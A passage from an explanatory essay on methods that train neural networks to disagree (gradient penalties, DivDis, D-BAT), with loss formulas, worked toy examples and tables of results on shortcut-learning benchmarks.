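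## Methods that train models to disagree

Counting how many seeds learn each rule reveals little about a rule that ordinary training hardly ever produces. On the joined MNIST and CIFAR10 pictures, essentially every network used the digit, so the runs did not show how a network that used the vehicle would behave. Diversification methods search for such rules directly. They train several models on the same labelled examples and add a penalty to the loss when the models are too similar, so that the models fit the same data but disagree elsewhere. Researchers have measured similarity in different ways, and the choice of measure affects which rules they find.

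### Penalising similar input gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a model's score would change if each input value changed slightly. If a model classifies the joined pictures by digit, its gradient is large at the pixels of the digit and close to zero at those of the vehicle. For two models with scores g₁ and g₂, the similarity at a training example x is the dot product of their gradients:

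δ₁₂(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

The product is large if both models depend on the same inputs in the same way, and zero if they depend on entirely different ones. The full loss for a collection of models is

Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₓ δᵢⱼ(x),

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the models train at the same time, starting from different random weights.

The method relies on the fact that, close to a training example, a model's output is roughly its output at the example plus the gradient multiplied by the distance from it. The training label determines the output at the example, so that term is nearly the same for every model. If the gradients differ, the predictions diverge as the input moves away from the training data.

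Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four pictures: an MNIST digit, a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset, a garment from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle from CIFAR10. All four pictures predicted the label in training, but only one still did in each of the four test sets. For each test set, the table gives the accuracy of the best network in a collection, averaged over five collections.

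| Training | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 networks, different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Without the penalty, all 160 networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the other blocks. Under the odds calculation, this unanimity implies a gap of at least 5.7 bits. With the penalty, the networks in every collection used all four blocks between them, but each network typically did well on only one.

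As with the joined pictures, simplicity may not explain the whole gap. Networks reached only 68.7% when trained on the vehicle alone. Each had a few thousand weights, too few to memorise all the exceptions among 51,200 training examples. A network that used only the vehicle would therefore almost certainly have had a higher training loss than one that used the digit, so even a prior with no preference for simplicity would have favoured the digit.

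Models can also have different gradients and still learn the same rule. When Teney and colleagues trained their models one after another instead of together, each new model relied on a different pixel of the same digit. Other researchers later reimplemented the method on collages with twice the resolution, and 16 penalised networks again used only the digit.

### Making predictions statistically independent

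*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares what models predict instead of which inputs they depend on. Its method, DivDis, needs a second, unlabelled set of examples in which the competing features do not always occur together. If the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a model could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. These two rules give different answers on unlabelled photographs of cows in the desert, but the photographs do not show which rule is correct.

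DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction from the same internal features. The loss has three parts:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L(fᵢ) is the usual loss of head i on the labelled examples. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

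I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over the unlabelled examples, that head i predicts a and head j predicts b. The sum covers all pairs of predictions. The last part of the loss compares each head's overall mix of predictions with an expected mix, which discourages a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads can disagree completely while using the same feature, if one always gives the opposite answer to the other. Each head's answer would then determine the other's, so their mutual information would be as high as that of two identical heads.

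To choose between heads that have learned different rules, DivDis obtains correct labels for the few unlabelled examples, usually 16, on which the heads disagree most strongly. It keeps the head that gets the most of these right. On the joined MNIST and CIFAR10 pictures, one label was enough to identify the better of two heads.

### Rewarding opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do reward maximum disagreement. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution. For two classes, the second model's loss is

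L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂),

where A is the average over the unlabelled examples of

−log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The penalty is therefore close to zero when they confidently disagree and very large when they confidently agree.

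Pagliardini and colleagues found that training one model after the other worked better than training both together, whereas Teney and colleagues found the opposite with gradients. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both models at once on a toy problem, both learned boundaries that were more complex than necessary instead of the simplest rule. In sequential training, the first model still learns the ordinary solution.

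### An example with two features

Suppose each object has a colour and a shape, both coded as 0 or 1. The training data contain only (0, 0) objects, labelled 0, and (1, 1) objects, labelled 1. Four rules fit these data perfectly. A model can output the colour's value, output the shape's value, output 1 only if both features are 1, or output 1 if at least one of them is.

The table shows the penalty, in bits, for each rule the second model could learn if the first model has learned to follow the colour. For D-BAT, the unlabelled data contain equal numbers of the mixed objects (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%. For DivDis, all four combinations are equally common, and both heads are certain of their answers.

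| Second model's rule | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) | D-BAT penalty | DivDis mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 6.64 | 1 |
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Either | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.31 |

The training loss is the same in every row, so the penalty determines which rule the second model learns. With both methods, it learns to follow the shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for D-BAT in the same setting.

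Swapping the two sets of unlabelled data causes problems for both methods. If DivDis is given only mixed objects, a colour head and a shape head always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 1 bit, the same as for two heads that both follow colour, while a head that gives each answer a probability of 50% incurs no penalty. If D-BAT is given all four combinations, it also penalises the models for agreeing on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the training labels require them to agree. The second model then has to balance disagreement against accuracy or confidence on the training data.

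### Comparison with ordinary ensembles

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed all training images in which the bird and background did not match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and the gradient penalty with two models scored 33.4%.

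DivDis used a few labels to choose between its heads, so Lee and colleagues gave the ordinary ensemble the same advantage. The ensemble's accuracy rose only to 36.0%. Choosing between two networks cannot help much if both have learned to rely on the background.

The table compares ordinary training with both methods on a wider range of tasks. In the first five rows, an easy feature predicted every training label. The figures in the first two rows are for the hardest group of examples, and the rest are for the whole test set.

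| Task | Method | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matching images only | DivDis | 34.8% (two networks) | 82.4% |
| MNLI, negation words match the label | DivDis | 22.8% (one network) | 71.5% |
| Coloured digits | D-BAT | 12.3% (one network) | 90.2% |
| Digit and garment | D-BAT | 52.9% (one network) | 94.8% |
| Digit and vehicle | D-BAT | 50.0% (one network) | 73.3% |
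| Waterbirds, original | D-BAT | 85.8% (two networks) | 87.5% |
| Office-Home, everyday objects | D-BAT | 52.0% (two networks) | 52.7% |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | D-BAT | 80.9% (two networks) | 91.9% |

In the last three rows, the D-BAT figure is also for an ensemble of two. The gains there are mostly small. In the original Waterbirds data, the background matches the bird in only 95% of training images, and ordinary networks already learn to make considerable use of the bird. The exception is Camelyon17, where the model has to recognise tumours in images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

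These baselines contain few ordinary runs. If one run in 20 learned to recognise the bird, an ensemble of two would include no such run 90% of the time. Pagliardini and colleagues did not test ordinary ensembles on the three tasks with a perfect shortcut, because they expected every network to fail. The 160 networks trained on collages are much better evidence of how rarely ordinary training produces the alternative rules.

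Higher accuracy does not prove that a penalty made the models more diverse. Teney and colleagues trained collections of 64 models to recognise activities such as climbing, using photographs of rock climbing for training and ice climbing for testing. With different seeds alone, the average accuracy was 62.0% and the best model reached 64.9%. With a penalty that compared the models' gradients, the average was 64.4% and the best was 67.1%. The gap between the best model and the average was 2.9 points without the penalty and 2.7 with it, so the penalty seems to have raised accuracy across the collection without widening the spread. A penalty that only made each model's gradients smaller, without comparing models, gave a best accuracy of 67.0%.

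The penalty had a clearer effect on diversity in a task with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. During training, accuracy on the unfamiliar style varied far more among the penalised models than among independent ones, reaching both higher and lower values. The best of 64 penalised models finally averaged 84.2% across the four styles, a modest gain over the 82.9% achieved with different seeds alone.

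### The role of the unlabelled data

The success of DivDis and D-BAT depends heavily on which combinations of features the unlabelled data contain. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this with the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut gives the correct answer. At a ratio of 0, the shortcut is always wrong, and at 0.5, with two classes, it is no better than a guess.

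They varied this ratio on the joined digits and vehicles. D-BAT worked best at 0 and DivDis at 0.5, which matches the example with colour and shape. Moving away from the best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and neither changing the penalty strength nor using more models recovered the lost accuracy. At a ratio of 1, no method of this kind can work, because the two rules never disagree on the unlabelled data.

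A model trained with D-BAT can also satisfy the penalty without learning a useful second rule. If the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the model can use the old feature on the training pictures and reverse its answer on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It may partly explain why accuracy on vehicles was only 58.0% when they replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other CIFAR10 categories such as frogs and cats, compared with 73.3% when the unlabelled data came from the test distribution. On digits joined with garments, a similar change lowered accuracy less, from 94.8% to 89.0%.

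### The model's own bias under a penalty

Disagreement alone is a weak requirement. As in the MNIST study, a flexible network can fit the training data and still label other examples in almost any way. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for 100 unlabelled examples and two classes, there can be 199 sets of labels that are each at most 50% correct, with every pair agreeing on at most half the examples. A collection of models could therefore be extremely diverse without any of them doing better than guessing.

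In practice, two models are often enough to find a useful alternative, so the learning algorithm must still favour some rules strongly, even with the penalty. Benoit and colleagues checked this by scoring how closely a learned rule matches the bias of the network and its training method. The penalty could have destroyed this match, but the models that DivDis and D-BAT produced still matched the bias. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly want the second model to find one of the few simplest rules that fit, though not necessarily the simplest.

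Which rules count as simple depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues found that switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points on Waterbirds with only matching images and on Office-Home. Training more models did not help: with the second-best choice for D-BAT on Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest group was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models.

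They also built a task in which the architecture and the unlabelled data had to suit each other. The correct rule divided the ten CIFAR10 classes into two sets of five. They chose two other labelling rules, one that a fully connected network readily learns and one that ResNet18, a convolutional network, readily learns. The training set contained only images for which all three rules gave the same label.

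| Unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule always opposes the fully connected network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Correct rule always opposes ResNet18's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the correct rule was unrelated to the other network's preferred rule on the unlabelled data. D-BAT succeeded when the correct rule contradicted the one the first model had learned, because the second model could then satisfy the penalty by learning the correct rule. The labelled images were the same in all four cases, so the ambiguity in the data does not by itself determine which rule ordinary training finds first. As with the bracket strings, no single ranking of rules by simplicity would apply to both networks.

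### Forced and spontaneous disagreement

Finding a second rule that fits the training data equally well proves that the data do not determine the rule, but it does not contradict a sharp simplicity prior. Under such a prior, if one rule is 20 bits more complex than another, ordinary sampling would produce the more complex one only about once in a million runs, even if both fit the data perfectly. A diversification method can still find that rule.

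The result is still useful to someone who doubts that the prior is sharp. The odds calculation requires a list of competing rules, and the successful methods found recognisable ones, such as the shape of a digit or the type of bird, instead of arbitrary sets of labels. A researcher could measure the complexity of these rules separately and look for pairs with nearly equal complexity. Both rules in a pair would also have to fit the data equally well, which was almost certainly not true of the digits and vehicles in the collages.

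The need for a penalty is better evidence about ordinary training. If different seeds often found the second rule, a researcher could train many models and keep the best. The 160 unanimous networks suggest a strong preference for the digit, and Lee and colleagues argue that random seeds produce too little variety to cover the rules that fit the training data. However, they and the other researchers deliberately chose tasks in which ordinary training relies on a shortcut, so their results cannot show how common such a strong preference is.

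Lee and colleagues altered the MNLI training set so that words such as "never" were perfectly correlated with the label "contradiction". Models trained the ordinary way then scored 22.8% on the hardest group, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and doing much better required DivDis. Yet the 100 BERT copies, fine-tuned on the unaltered data, differed widely in how they handled swapped subjects and objects without any penalty for agreeing. Even within the same kind of task, models can disagree spontaneously about one pair of rules but need to be trained to disagree about another.

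Ordinary runs can also agree when no feature is simpler than the others. Lee and colleagues trained independent models on points with three coordinates, all equally informative about the label. The models all used a roughly equal mixture of the coordinates rather than dividing into three groups, one per coordinate, while the heads of DivDis relied much more on individual coordinates. Seeds had split between coordinates in the slab data, but a linear classifier can add several coordinates with almost no increase in complexity. Agreement on the mixture is therefore not evidence that any one coordinate has a large advantage over another.

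The preference for the first rule could come from the order of learning as well as from the prior. In a version of this task with two coordinates, both DivDis heads first learned the same function as an ordinary model, then moved apart while continuing to fit the labelled data. Training could therefore leave the first solution, at least in this toy problem. But the penalty steadily pushed training towards the second rule, so this does not show that an ordinary run would eventually have left the first.

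That push also prevents the results from measuring the prior. If training with D-BAT sampled from a posterior, the penalty would multiply each rule's probability by 2^(−αnA), where n is the number of unlabelled examples and A is the average penalty in bits. For a simple rule and a more complex one that fit equally well, the odds in favour of the complex rule would be

2^(αnΔA − d) to 1,

where d is the simpler rule's original advantage in bits and ΔA is the difference between the two penalties. In the colour and shape example, ΔA is about 6.6 bits. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and α = 1, the penalty would contribute 6,600 bits, so the second model would learn the shape rule under almost any prior. Its success would show only that d is less than about 6,600.

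A researcher could use this weakness to measure the gap, by reducing α until the second model returns to the first rule. If the formula held, the switch would occur at α = d/(nΔA). Like the experiments that make the complex feature more reliable, this could measure gaps far too large to detect by counting seeds. The result would depend on the assumption that penalised training draws samples from the corresponding posterior, which nobody has tested for these methods.

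Camelyon17 shows how uncertain such a reading would be. Pagliardini and colleagues got their best results there with α at only 10⁻⁶, so over several hundred thousand images, a difference of 6.6 bits per image would contribute only a few bits in total. Taken literally, this means the ordinary rule and the better one would be nearly tied, and a fair share of ordinary runs should learn the better one. Apparently none of the three ordinary runs did, since they averaged 80.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But with a gap of 3 bits, three runs would all learn the simpler rule about 70% of the time. The networks may also have been far more than 99% confident, which would greatly increase the penalty for each agreement and allow a larger gap. Training 100 ordinary networks on the same images would test directly whether the two rules are nearly tied.
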